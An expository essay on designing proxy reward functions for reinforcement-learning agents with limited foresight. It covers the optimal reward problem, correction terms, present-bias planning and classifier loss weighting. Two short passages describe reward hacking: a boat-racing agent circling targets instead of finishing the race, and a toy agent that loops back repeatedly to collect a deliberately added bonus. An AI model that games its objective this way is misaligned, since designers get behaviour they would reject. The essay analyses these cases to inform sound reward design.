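# Designing proxy objectives for agents with limited foresight

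## A designer who can see further than the agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, chooses its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer decides what earns reward, usually by writing down a measure of what the system should achieve and giving the agent that measure as its goal. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) remark that researchers seldom ask whether the agent's goal should match the designer's, and argue that it often should not when the agent's powers are limited.

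The designer's objective is the measure by which the designer judges the final outcome, and the proxy objective is the one the agent receives. A designer has reason to make them differ when the agent has bounded foresight, meaning that it cannot predict some consequences of its actions, either because it looks too few steps ahead or because it lacks facts that the designer has. When the agent is a person, economists call the designer's counterpart the principal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a human agent already has their own wishes, whereas the designer of a program sets its goal.

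Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Path A pays 1 on the first move and nothing afterwards. Path B pays nothing on the first two moves and 10 on the third. Each position the agent can occupy is a state: the fork itself, the points one and two moves down B, and the end of either path. At the fork the agent has two actions, to enter A or to enter B, and further down B it can only go on. A reward is the number that comes with a move. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor of 0.9 for each move of delay, so from the fork the 10 is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The discounted sum of the rewards along a path is its return. A returns 1, B returns 8.1, and a designer who judges by return wants B. (The technical name for such a set-up, with its states, actions, rewards and possibly random rules for getting from one state to the next, is a Markov decision process.)

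Now give the agent exactly the designer's objective and let it plan a fixed number of moves ahead. That number is its planning horizon. Sorg and colleagues define the score of an action *a* in a state *s*, for an agent with horizon *d*, as

$$Q_d(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{d-1}(s',a')\bigr],\qquad Q_0=0.$$

Here *T* is the agent's estimate of how likely each next state is, *R* the reward for the move and γ the discount factor. The agent adds the reward of the next move to the discounted score of the best continuation, and does the same for that continuation, until it runs out of moves. Whatever lies beyond the last move counts as zero. At the fork this gives:

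| Planning horizon | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 moves | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 moves | 1 | 8.1 | B |

The one-step agent has the right objective and calculates correctly, but the designer gets 1 when 8.1 was available. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 2 for the first move into B. The one-step agent compares 1 with 2, enters B, and reaches the 10 two moves later. The agent counts the 2 when choosing its move, but the designer never receives it. An added reward like this, which makes up for consequences the agent does not foresee, is a correction term.

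A short horizon is easy to mistake for heavy discounting. An agent with a discount factor of 0.3 would also take A, but only after counting the 10 and discounting it to 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9. It values waiting less than the designer does, and a longer horizon would not change its choice.

Missing facts are a separate limit. If the agent's model of the environment leaves out the 10, the agent scores B at zero and takes A, however far ahead it plans. Telling it about the 10 would fix the problem. The one-step agent, by contrast, may have a perfect model and still make no use of anything past the first move. Sorg and colleagues built a simulated foraging agent of each kind. One could see its food but planned too few moves to reach it. The other could plan any number of moves ahead but could not see the food until it stood on top of it.

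*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) formally treats the case of a designer who can observe more than the agent. The designer has a separate stream of observations, which may include everything the agent observes and more, forms preferences over the histories in that stream, and sends the agent a reward computed from them. At the fork, such a designer could see the end of B and give a reward of 10 whenever the agent got there, even if the agent couldn't perceive why. But that reward is still the designer's own objective, and it arrives only after the agent reaches the end of B. An agent that has never been there has no reason to expect the 10, though it may find it by trial and error if it explores far and often enough. For the designer's better view to help beforehand, some of the reward has to come earlier than the outcome it is for, and the agent's objective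 then differs from the designer's.

### The optimal reward problem

The bonus of 2 came from looking at the fork and guessing. The general version of the task is the optimal reward problem: among the reward functions available, find the one whose resulting behaviour gives the designer the highest expected return. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states it in one line, which in slightly simplified notation reads

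$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(h)\;\big|\;h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\bigr].$$

𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to consider, *G(R)* is the agent with reward function *R*, *M* is the environment, *h* is the history that results when the agent acts in *M*, and *U* is the designer's score for that history. To evaluate a candidate *R*, one runs *G(R)* in *M*, scores the resulting history with *U*, and averages over chance. Because *U* does not depend directly on *R*, a reward function matters only through the behaviour it causes, and a high total of the agent's own reward has no value to the designer in itself.

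The fork is small enough to solve exactly. Let the candidates be the designer's reward plus a bonus *b* for entering B. With the one-step agent, the designer earns 1 if *b* is below 1 and 8.1 if *b* is above 1, so infinitely many bonuses are optimal, but the designer's own objective, *b* = 0, is not one of them. The three-step agent compares 8.1 + *b* with 1, so for that agent *b* = 0 is optimal. An agent with a horizon of zero scores every option at zero and picks at random. It earns the designer 4.55 on average whatever the bonus, more than the 1 that the one-step agent earns with the designer's own objective. The best reward function therefore depends on both the agent and the environment, and specifying the task alone does not determine it.

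Sorg shows that if the set 𝓡 includes the designer's own objective, the optimal reward does at least as well as that objective, because the maximum over a set cannot fall below any of its members. This guarantee is modest. The gain may be small, designers may not find the maximum (Sorg expects them to settle for approximations), and the result holds only for the environment *M* in the formula, which may not be the one the agent ends up in. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, use the term "weak mitigation" for the finding from early work on the problem that a limited agent does better under some reward functions.

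The condition on the set 𝓡 is more restrictive than it seems. The designer may score a whole history in any way, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Bowling and colleagues worked out when rewards that depend only on the latest step can express the designer's preferences exactly. The preferences must satisfy five conditions, four of which are the classical axioms of rational choice: they rank every pair of prospects, contain no cycles, don't change when both prospects are mixed with the same third one, and make some gamble between a better and a worse prospect exactly as good as any given prospect in between. The fifth is that adding the same first step to two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor serves as the discount. A designer who wants to maximize one quantity while keeping another above a minimum can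 violate the mixing condition, and then no such reward expresses the designer's preferences exactly. An agent restricted to these rewards then gets a proxy however far it can see, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The problem began as a question about where animals' rewards come from. Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given, but *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats evolution as its designer. A fitness function scores an animal's whole life, and the inborn reward drives learning during that life. The optimal reward is the one that yields the highest expected fitness across the environments the animal might be born into. In one of the paper's simulations, fitness rose only when the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the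 best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards led the agent to stay near the water for its own sake, which made it thirsty far less often but also much less fit.

In a longer paper that followed, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues made the general point that rewards only distantly related to fitness can compensate for an agent's limits. They found the same idea in the work of the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature that fully understood the world would need no desire except for descendants, but that a creature without that understanding does better with a desire for food and sex. Sorg then moved the problem from evolution to engineering, with one designer and one environment. This changes little formally, because a distribution over possible environments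 is equivalent to a single environment that begins by choosing one of them at random. By then, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) treated it as established that a designer may benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own, and turned to methods for improving the reward while the agent runs.

### Deliberate proxies and accidental ones

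Much of the literature on proxy objectives is about mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for scoring points, and the agent learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) relays a finding about published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under the most risk-averse of them, a policy would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. These are cases of accidental misspecification, in which the designers failed to write down what they wanted.

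A designer uses a deliberate proxy when they know what they want but give the agent a different objective, because this particular agent will then achieve more of what they want. For example, a designer who cares only about wins might reward a chess program for capturing the queen. Sorg sets aside a separate problem, which he calls preference elicitation. A designer who forgets to penalise a car for driving on the shoulder has this problem, and better planning by the car will not solve it.

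A proxy is deliberate in this sense only if closing its gap would make the result worse. Knowing about the gap is not enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why rewards end up misspecified, and in several of them the designer knows a term is missing but leaves it out because adding it would take too much engineering, or because they plan to fix it in the next version. Those gaps don't compensate for anything, and closing them would improve the result if it took no extra work. "Accidental" does not mean rare, since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

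*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies accidental proxies, where an agent maximises an approximation of preferences too complex to codify. The paper assumes that, given the true preferences, the approximation carries no further information about the environment. The agent knows the environment and optimises fully within it, and under the paper's conditions this competence produces catastrophe unless the designer conveys an impractically large amount of information about the preferences. A deliberate proxy violates the assumption about information. The designer sets the bonus of 2 because of what lies at the end of B, so the bonus carries some of the designer's knowledge of the environment to an agent that lacks it or cannot use it. The theorem is therefore not an argument against deliberate proxies as such, but it gives no reason to trust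 them with a very capable agent either.

A reward function that misranks outcomes on purpose can look identical to one that does so by mistake. In another of Sorg's simulations, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them to catch fish, worth 1.0 each. The agent took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between roughly 12,000 and 25,000 steps, long enough to learn fishing but too short to benefit from it, the best reward function Sorg found gave a large reward for worms and a large penalty for fish. From 26,000 steps, the signs were reversed. Someone who knew the designer's values and saw the shorter-lived agent's reward function could reasonably report a sign error, since a careless designer might have produced the same function.

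Telling the cases apart requires comparing how the agent performs with the proxy reward and how it would have performed with the designer's own objective, in the same environment and by the designer's measure. The reward function doesn't contain this comparison, but someone who can rerun the agent with each objective can make it. The comparison settles the matter only if the designer's measure is sound, which was in doubt in the driving case. Bowling and colleagues' better-informed designer makes an auditor's work even harder, because the reasons for a reward may lie in observations missing from the agent's records.

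The same reward function can also help a one-step agent and mislead one that sees further. Suppose the fork has an added free move from the first point on B back to the start, and entering B still earns a bonus of 2. The one-step agent is indifferent between going on and going back, so it may go back a few times before it reaches the 10. An agent with a horizon of four moves never reaches it. From the first point on B, this agent values going on at 9, and going back for a second bonus before finishing at 1.8 + 7.29 = 9.09. It goes back, and because it faces the same choice each time it re-enters B, it keeps going back and the designer gets nothing. This is reward hacking, behaviour that scores highly on the given objective in a way the designer would reject. Here it results from a bonus that the designer deliberately added to correct for an agent's shorter horizon.

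## Deciding whether the agent needs a different objective

The bonus of 2 is one way to get the one-step agent to take path B. Without changing the objective, the designer could instead give the agent a fact it lacks, dictate its action in every situation, lengthen its planning horizon, or remove path A. None of these adds a bonus that a more far-sighted agent could collect twice, so a designer should check whether any of them would work before turning to a proxy.

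Looking further ahead takes more computation. An agent that has two actions at every move and checks every sequence scores 8 sequences to look three moves ahead and about a million to look twenty ahead. Programs avoid much of this work when many sequences lead to the same state, but in a large environment, looking far enough ahead to include the moves that matter may still take more computation than the designer has. If the designer has enough, there is no shortsightedness left for a proxy to correct, and Sorg and colleagues found that agents with long enough horizons gained nothing from one.

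Giving the agent a fact helps only if the agent can use it. Telling the one-step agent about the 10 does not help it, and an agent that represents only the square it stands on cannot use a map.

### What each side knows

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food and not only about offspring. They describe evolution metaphorically as a principal that chooses an individual's utility function, the numerical objective that the individual maximises. The principal knows a fact *s* that stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the energy value of fatty food. The individual observes a local fact *t*, such as the position and strength of nearby prey. An action's contribution to fitness depends on both facts, and the best action given both is *x\**(*s*, *t*). In this model, the individual reasons without error and lacks only information.

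Rayo and Robson distinguish four cases, based on whether the agent knows *s* and whether its utility can depend on *t*. The table shows what works in each case.

| | Utility can depend on the agent's local fact | Utility cannot depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent knows the designer's fact** | The designer's own objective, or a rule for every situation | The designer's own objective |
| **Agent does not know it** | A rule for every situation | A proxy |

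If the agent knows both facts, the designer's own objective is already best, because the agent solves the same problem the designer would. If the agent doesn't know *s* but its utility can depend on *t*, the designer can give it a utility of 1 for taking the best action in its situation and 0 for anything else. The agent doesn't need to know why that action is best, but the designer must work out the best action for every situation in advance. Thirty yes-or-no observations already allow more than a billion combinations, so this takes little work only when a short rule covers them all.

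The remaining case is an agent that doesn't know *s* and whose utility cannot depend on *t*. With the designer's objective, this agent's choice depends only on *t*, but the best action also depends on *s*. Rayo and Robson show that its choices can then be right for at most one value of *s*. A proxy objective can include *s*, and they prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable correction term makes the agent choose exactly the action it would choose if it knew both *s* and *t*.

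They believe this last case describes humans best, but their reasons are biological. No one is born knowing that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children, but compatible mates smell good to us. Their argument against hard-wiring, which they call speculative, is that an intelligent animal that adapts its choices by inference is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions. An engineer can often write the missing fact directly into a program's model, which evolution apparently could not do for us.

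How much the designer can gain from a proxy objective depends on how knowledge is divided between designer and agent. In Rayo and Robson's simplest example, the agent picks a number, and the designer's loss is the squared distance between that number and an unknown target. Suppose the number is the amount of food to store for a winter of unknown length. The designer has an estimate from past winters and the agent has one from this autumn's weather, both correct on average but with independent random errors. If the agent acts on one estimate alone, the expected loss is that estimate's variance (its mean squared error). Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a smaller expected loss than using either alone.

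| Variance of designer's estimate | Variance of agent's estimate | Loss if the agent uses only its own | Loss if the designer dictates an amount | Loss if the agent combines both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.098 |

A proxy is worth using when the designer and the agent each know something useful that the other does not. If their estimates are equally good, combining them halves the loss. Dictating an amount works almost as well as a proxy if the designer's estimate is far better, as does giving the agent the designer's own objective if the agent's estimate is far better.

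Telling the agent the designer's estimate also reduces the loss to 2, without changing the objective. A designer who also changes the objective counts the same estimate twice. With equal variances, the agent would then give the designer's estimate three quarters of the weight instead of the correct half, and the loss would rise to 2.5. Rayo and Robson write in the 2013 version of their paper that the best strength of a preference depends on both an outcome's significance and the agent's ignorance of that significance. The correction term should therefore be weaker for a better-informed agent.

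### Changing rewards or removing options

Removing path A gets the one-step agent into B, but it also stops the agent from taking A on a day when A is better. This is a loss only if the agent could recognise such a day. Rayo and Robson give the example of a hiker on Baffin Island who might meet polar bears and rivers. A hiker has few good reasons to walk up to a bear, so the hiker would lose almost nothing if that option were removed. Rivers are the greater danger in total because the hiker meets so many of them, but there are often good reasons to cross one. The hiker on the bank is best placed to judge when to cross, and a ban would stop the hiker from using that judgement.

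The most exact comparison of the two methods comes from work on present bias, the tendency to overweight immediate costs and benefits. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) represents a task as a graph of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The agent multiplies the cost of its next step by a number *b* greater than 1 and adds the true cost of the later steps. It continues only if the reward at the goal is at least this perceived cost.

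Present bias differs from bounded foresight. The agents in this paper are "sophisticated", meaning that they correctly predict every later step, including how their own bias will affect them. They choose badly because they weight the future badly, so neither new facts nor a longer horizon would help. A "naive" present-biased agent makes one wrong prediction, since it expects to choose without bias later on. The model is still useful here because it shows what each method can do for an agent that chooses badly.

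In the counterexample, *b* is 4 and the reward at the goal is 52. Going from the start to a point U costs 8. From U, the agent can go directly to W, which costs 10, or go through V, which costs 5 to reach V and 6 more to reach W. The last step, from W to the goal, costs 10.

| Where the agent stands | Plan | Perceived cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Detour through V | 4 × 8 + 5 + 6 + 10 = 53 |
| Start | Directly to W | 4 × 8 + 10 + 10 = 52 |
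| U | Detour through V | 4 × 5 + 6 + 10 = 36 |
| U | Directly to W | 4 × 10 + 10 = 50 |
| W | To the goal | 4 × 10 = 40 |

The detour costs 1 more in total, but its first step has a low cost, so an agent at U will take it. The agent knows this from the start, so it perceives a cost of 53 for a reward of 52 and doesn't begin. If the designer deletes the step from U to V, the perceived cost falls to 52, and the agent begins and finishes the task.

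Suppose the designer keeps the whole graph and splits the 52 into smaller rewards along the way. At W the agent needs at least 40 on the last step, since rewards it has already collected no longer motivate it. To make the agent go directly from U to W, the designer must add another 14 to close the gap between 50 and 36, for a total of 54. If the designer accepts the detour instead, the rewards along it must add up to 53, so 52 is too little either way. Kleinberg and colleagues construct another graph in which intermediate rewards must total about twice what deletion requires, and they leave open how large the ratio can become.

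This result depends on a fixed budget and on rewards that can only be positive. An employer who raises the total from 52 to 54 pays 2 more, but a program's designer can increase a number in the reward function without spending anything. The designer can also add penalties. A penalty of 4 on the step from U to V raises the perceived cost of the detour at U to 52, so the agent goes directly to W and never incurs the penalty. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) notes that penalties are at least as powerful as removing choices in this family of models. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) shows that they can be up to 1/β times more efficient, where β is at most 1 and smaller values mean a stronger bias. Removing choices therefore beats adding rewards, but not every other change to the agent's objective.

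Adjusting rewards can also backfire, because an agent may refuse a task for a larger reward that it would start for a smaller one. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' graphs, with *b* equal to 2, the agent needs 3 units of effort to reach a midpoint. From there it can finish at once with 3 more units, or take an effortless step and then a final step that needs 5. With a reward of 9, the agent knows it would give up before the final step, which would feel like 10 units. It therefore plans to finish at once from the midpoint, the whole task feels like 9 units, and it starts. With a reward of 10, it knows it would take the effortless step and then the final one. The whole task now feels like 11 units, so it refuses. With a reward of 11, it starts.

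Removing options can also fail. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev et al., 2026) describes an engineer, Bob, who gives later costs half their true weight, and his team lead, Alice, who needs him to run a full evaluation of a product. Bob prefers a shortcut that skips the evaluation, with a perceived cost of 16. When Alice removes the shortcut, he takes a route with only partial testing, at a perceived cost of 18, instead of the full evaluation, at 20. To get the full evaluation, Alice must also add a low-cost link from the partial-testing route to the one she wants. Finding the smallest set of such edits is NP-hard even on graphs that are nearly trees, so no known method solves every case quickly.

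For agents that don't anticipate their own bias, choosing which steps to delete is also hard to do even approximately. Albers and Kraft cite a proof that, in a graph of *n* points, getting within a factor of √*n*/3 of the best deletion is NP-hard. For 900 points, that is a factor of 10. Their own algorithm finds penalties within a factor of 2 of the best. The problem is easier for sophisticated agents, which do anticipate their bias, because a fast method finds the deletions that minimise the reward they need. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a designer keeps deleting steps for as long as a sophisticated agent will still finish, a single path remains, so the designer is in effect dictating every action. This loses nothing in the planning graph, which contains no local facts for the agent to discover, but in Rayo and Robson's setting it would waste everything the agent knows.

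Removal regains the advantage when the agent learns by trial and error. Many games and simulators forbid some actions in some states, and a designer can either penalise the agent for trying them or mask them by setting their probability to zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking kept working as the number of forbidden actions grew, whereas penalised agents sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difference. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so training it to avoid an action where it is forbidden also makes the action less likely in unvisited states where it is allowed. But the masked actions in this work were impossible anyway. Masking an action that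 is merely a bad idea most of the time would, like banning the hiker from rivers, also block it when it is a good idea.

### An objective that hinders learning

An agent can also do badly with the designer's own objective because that objective is a poor one to learn from. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often train a classifier on a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) that weights pneumonia more heavily. The paper used a weight of 99 to 1 and compared two procedures. The first trained the classifier on the weighted loss. The second trained it on the unweighted loss and then converted its probabilities with a formula that applies the weights. The paper judged both by the weighted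 loss on new images, and scaled the weights so that both procedures started from the same expected loss.

Training without the weights and applying them afterwards gave better results. Over five runs on chest X-rays, the average weighted loss for pneumonia was 0.749 with this method, about 7% lower than the 0.805 from weighted training. The worst run with the weights applied afterwards (0.755) beat the best run with weighted training (0.796). The average loss was also lower for three other lung and heart conditions, though only slightly for infiltration (0.211 against 0.214). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with the extra weight on cats, applying the weights afterwards reduced the loss from 0.033 to 0.024.

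The gains are smaller when measured on the final label instead of the probability. With the same weights, the score for correct labels rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but didn't change for two of the other conditions. The weights don't explain the small gains, since a classifier trained without them did significantly worse on the weighted measures than one trained with them.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the loss function determines both which probabilities the classifier should report given what it has learned and how much it gains from learning more. In a simplified case with two labels, the best report under the 99-to-1 weights is 96% for a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia and 99% for a patient with a 60% chance. Learning to tell these patients apart barely changes the report or the loss, so training puts little pressure on the classifier to learn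 such differences over most of the probability range. Multiplying all the weights by a constant wouldn't help, because engineers would offset it by changing the size of the training steps. At extreme probabilities, however, the weighted loss rewards learning more strongly than the unweighted one does, so weighted training might do better on tasks that are very easy at first.

The unweighted loss is in effect a deliberate proxy, but it compensates for a limit in learning rather than in foresight. The classifier labels one image at a time, with no later consequences to account for, and Autor and colleagues don't analyze sequential decisions. Their remedy also restores the designer's objective before anyone acts on the output, whereas the one-step agent at the fork needs its bonus when it chooses.

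### A decision procedure

1. Run the agent with the designer's own objective. If the results are good enough by the designer's measure, keep it.
2. If they are not, find out why. An agent that lacks a fact, plans too few moves, overweights the present or has learned too little can make the same bad choice for different reasons.
3. Supply a missing fact if the agent can use it, and lengthen a short horizon if the extra computation is affordable. Keep the designer's objective in both cases.
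4. If the trouble is in learning, try training on a loss that teaches the agent more, and apply the designer's weights to its output afterwards.
5. If the agent will observe nothing useful that the designer couldn't plan for, dictate its actions.
6. Remove any option that is bad in every situation the agent could meet, after checking what the agent will do instead.
7. If the agent still chooses badly because of something only the designer knows or foresees, and its own local knowledge is worth keeping, give it a proxy. Compare the results with those from step 1, and work out the proxy again whenever the agent gains facts or a longer horizon.

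## Correcting for facts the agent does not know

Rayo and Robson derive a correction term that makes a single choice depend on both the fact the designer knows and the fact the agent knows, although neither party ever knows both.

An objective can carry knowledge that an agent could not gather for itself. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. An animal that tries each option once and keeps the one that did better, choosing at random after a tie, settles on B a third of the time. An animal born with a preference for A never makes this mistake, because its preference comes from natural selection and so reflects the results of both options for a great many of its ancestors.

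### The theorem and its proof

In Rayo and Robson's model, the designer's fact *s* and the agent's fact *t* are both clues to a state of the world, σ, which neither party can observe when it acts. Events happen in this order:

1. The designer observes *s* and chooses the agent's utility function *U*.
2. The agent observes *t* and chooses the action *x* that maximises its expected utility.
3. Chance settles σ. The designer receives the outcome *y* = φ(*x*, σ), which depends on the action and the state.

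In the food-storage example, σ is the amount of food that will be needed for the winter, *s* is the designer's estimate of σ, *t* is the agent's estimate of σ, and *x* is the amount the agent stores.

The agent has to form its expectations from *t* alone. According to the theorem, it will still choose *x\**(*s*, *t*), the best action given both clues, if its utility is the outcome plus a correction term α that depends only on the action and the designer's clue. For an action that is a single number, the formula is

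$$U=y+\alpha(x,s),\qquad \alpha(x,s)=-\int_0^{x}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varphi_x(z,\sigma)\mid t(z,s)\bigr]\,dz.$$

Here φ*ₓ* is the marginal outcome, the rate at which *y* changes as the action increases. The term *t*(*z*, *s*) is the observation that would make *z* the best action, given *s*. The expectation is the one an agent with that observation would form, and the integral adds up these expected marginal outcomes from 0 to *x*. The designer can calculate α without seeing *t* or σ, but needs to know how the outcome depends on the action and what the agent would believe after each possible observation.

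The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- A higher *s* or a higher *t* makes high values of σ more likely, and a higher *t* does so even for someone who doesn't know *s*.
- Each further increase in the action adds less to the outcome than the one before.
- A higher σ makes an increase in the action more valuable.
- If the action has several parts, such as storing food and storing firewood, increasing one part never makes another less valuable.

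The proof for a single-number action compares the marginal outcome the agent expects from a small increase in *x* with the amount the correction term takes away. The agent benefits from the increase if the first is larger. The formula sets the second equal to the marginal outcome expected by an agent with the observation *t*(*x*, *s*), for which *x* would be the best action. At the real agent's best action, this is the observation it has actually made, so the two amounts cancel and the agent has no reason to move. If the action is too small, *t*(*x*, *s*) is lower than the agent's actual observation. The agent therefore expects a higher state, and an increase is worth more to it than the correction takes away, so it increases the action. If the action is too large, the same reasoning leads the agent to reduce it. Its expected utility therefore has a single peak, at *x\**(*s*, *t*).

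The designer's own objective can be right for at most one value of *s*. A higher *s* raises the expected marginal outcome of every action, so an action that is best for one value is too small for any higher value. This is what Rayo and Robson mean when they call that objective "generically" not optimal.

The first assumption excludes some cases that matter in practice. Suppose the autumn sky is either red or blue, and only the designer knows which colour comes before a long winter. The agent can infer nothing about the winter from the colour, so it has the same beliefs after seeing either. With any utility function that cannot depend on the colour, it therefore stores the same amount in both cases. No correction term of this kind can help, although telling the agent what the colours mean would. Rayo and Robson also consider a version with finitely many states and an equal number of possible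 observations. In that version, some utility function exactly reproduces the informed agent's expected outcomes as long as the agent's beliefs after different observations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

### The correction for squared error

In the food-storage example, the outcome is *y* = −(*x* − σ)². If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors and neither party has any other information about σ, the best weighted average of them is

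$$x^{*}=\lambda s+(1-\lambda)t,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1/v_s}{1/v_s+1/v_t},$$

where *vₛ* and *vₜ* are the error variances of the designer's and the agent's estimates. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so λ is the designer's share of the total precision. The theorem's formula gives

$$U=y-\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(x-s)^2.$$

The weight λ/(1 − λ) equals *vₜ*/*vₛ*, the agent's error variance divided by the designer's.

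Rayo and Robson give only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let the error variance be 1 for the designer and 4 for the agent, so λ is 0.8 and the correction weight is 4. Suppose the designer's estimate is 10 and the agent's is 12. The best amount to store is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4. Given the designer's own objective, the agent would store 12. Given the proxy, it maximises −(*x* − 12)² − 4(*x* − 10)², apart from a constant, and stores 10.4.

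The correction pulls the agent towards the designer's estimate of 10. The designer does not need to know that the right answer is 10.4, and couldn't know it without the agent's estimate. The next table shows how the formula produces the correction term when the designer's estimate is 10.

| Amount stored | Agent's estimate that would make it best | Marginal outcome that agent would expect | Slope of the correction term |
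|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | −8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.4 | 12 | 3.2 | −3.2 |
| 11 | 15 | 8 | −8 |

The slopes in the last column lie on the line −8(*x* − 10), and a term with that slope is −4(*x* − 10)².

The expected loss falls from 4 with the designer's objective to 0.8 with the proxy. Most of this improvement comes from the designer's estimate, because dictating an amount of 10 would reduce the loss to 1. The agent's knowledge accounts for the remaining 0.2. Rayo and Robson measure the agent's autonomy by how strongly its choice responds to its own observation, relative to its response under the designer's objective. Here the autonomy is 0.2, so the agent stores 0.2 more if its estimate rises by 1.

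The same pattern holds for any outcome that is linear in the state, if the best estimate from both clues is their weighted average and the agent's own best estimate is *t*. The correction is then λ/(1 − λ) times the outcome the action would produce if the designer's estimate were right. Rayo and Robson apply this to a worker whose effort *x* earns σ*x* and costs *c*(*x*). With a correction weight of 4, the worker's utility is the true outcome plus 4(*sx* − *c*(*x*)). The worker acts as if effort cost five times as much and each unit earned an extra 4*s*. The apparent cost of effort therefore varies with how much the designer knows about a task, even when the true cost is the same. Rayo and Robson suggest this is why a 10-kilometre walk seems to take less effort with a magnificent view than on the way to work.

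A correction can also use another agent's choice. Suppose a second agent sees that the first stored 10.4, and its own independent estimate for the same winter is 8, also with a variance of 4. The best amount given all three estimates is then 10. Rayo and Robson's formula produces this choice by penalising the second agent for departing from the first agent's choice, here with a weight of 5. The penalty does not include the designer's estimate, because the first agent's choice already reflects it. The more precise the designer's estimate, the more closely the second agent should follow the first. Rayo and Robson connect this with an experiment in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey's fear, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers.

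### An agent that misjudges the odds

Rayo and Robson's agent reasons correctly from what it knows. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, study an agent that receives useful signals but turns them into probabilities badly. The agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky opportunity to eat. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It receives a noisy signal about each probability and must interpret both signals by the same fixed rule, even if one is much more reliable than the other.

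Samuelson and Swinkels again treat evolution as the designer. They argue that natural selection can make people like carrots far more easily than it can make them understand vitamin A, so evolution could not simply have given us better beliefs. But it can attach utility to the act of accepting. The agent gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus a bonus *k* for accepting, whether or not it succeeds.

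Let δ be the agent's estimate of *p* − *q*, the advantage of accepting. Without a bonus, the agent accepts when δ is above 0. With a bonus, it accepts when δ is above −*k*. Raising the bonus slightly therefore changes the decision only for options with an estimate close to −*k*. If the true advantage of those options is positive on average, the agent should accept more of them and the bonus should go up. If the average is negative, the bonus should go down. Provided that the expected true advantage never falls as the agent's estimate rises, the best bonus satisfies

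$$\mathbb{E}[\,p-q\mid\delta=-k\,]=0.$$

The agent should be indifferent about exactly those options that are, on average, worth as much as rejecting them. How badly it misjudges other options doesn't matter, because the bonus does not change what it does with them.

Suppose that when the agent estimates an advantage of δ, the expected true advantage is 0.5δ + 0.1. (These figures are not from Samuelson and Swinkels, who use a general straight line.) The best bonus is 0.2, because the expected true advantage reaches zero at δ = −0.2. A bonus of 0.05 would correct only the agent's average error: if its estimates average 0.1, the true advantage averages 0.15. If the estimates are spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.6, the results are as follows.

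| Bonus for accepting | Options the agent accepts | Average gain in success probability over always rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | δ above 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.05 | δ above −0.05 | 0.154 |
| 0.2 | δ above −0.2 | 0.160 |
| 0.4 | All | 0.150 |

With the smaller bonus, the agent still rejects options with estimates between −0.2 and −0.05, which are worth accepting on average. A bonus of 0.4 is no better than none, because it also makes the agent accept all the bad options.

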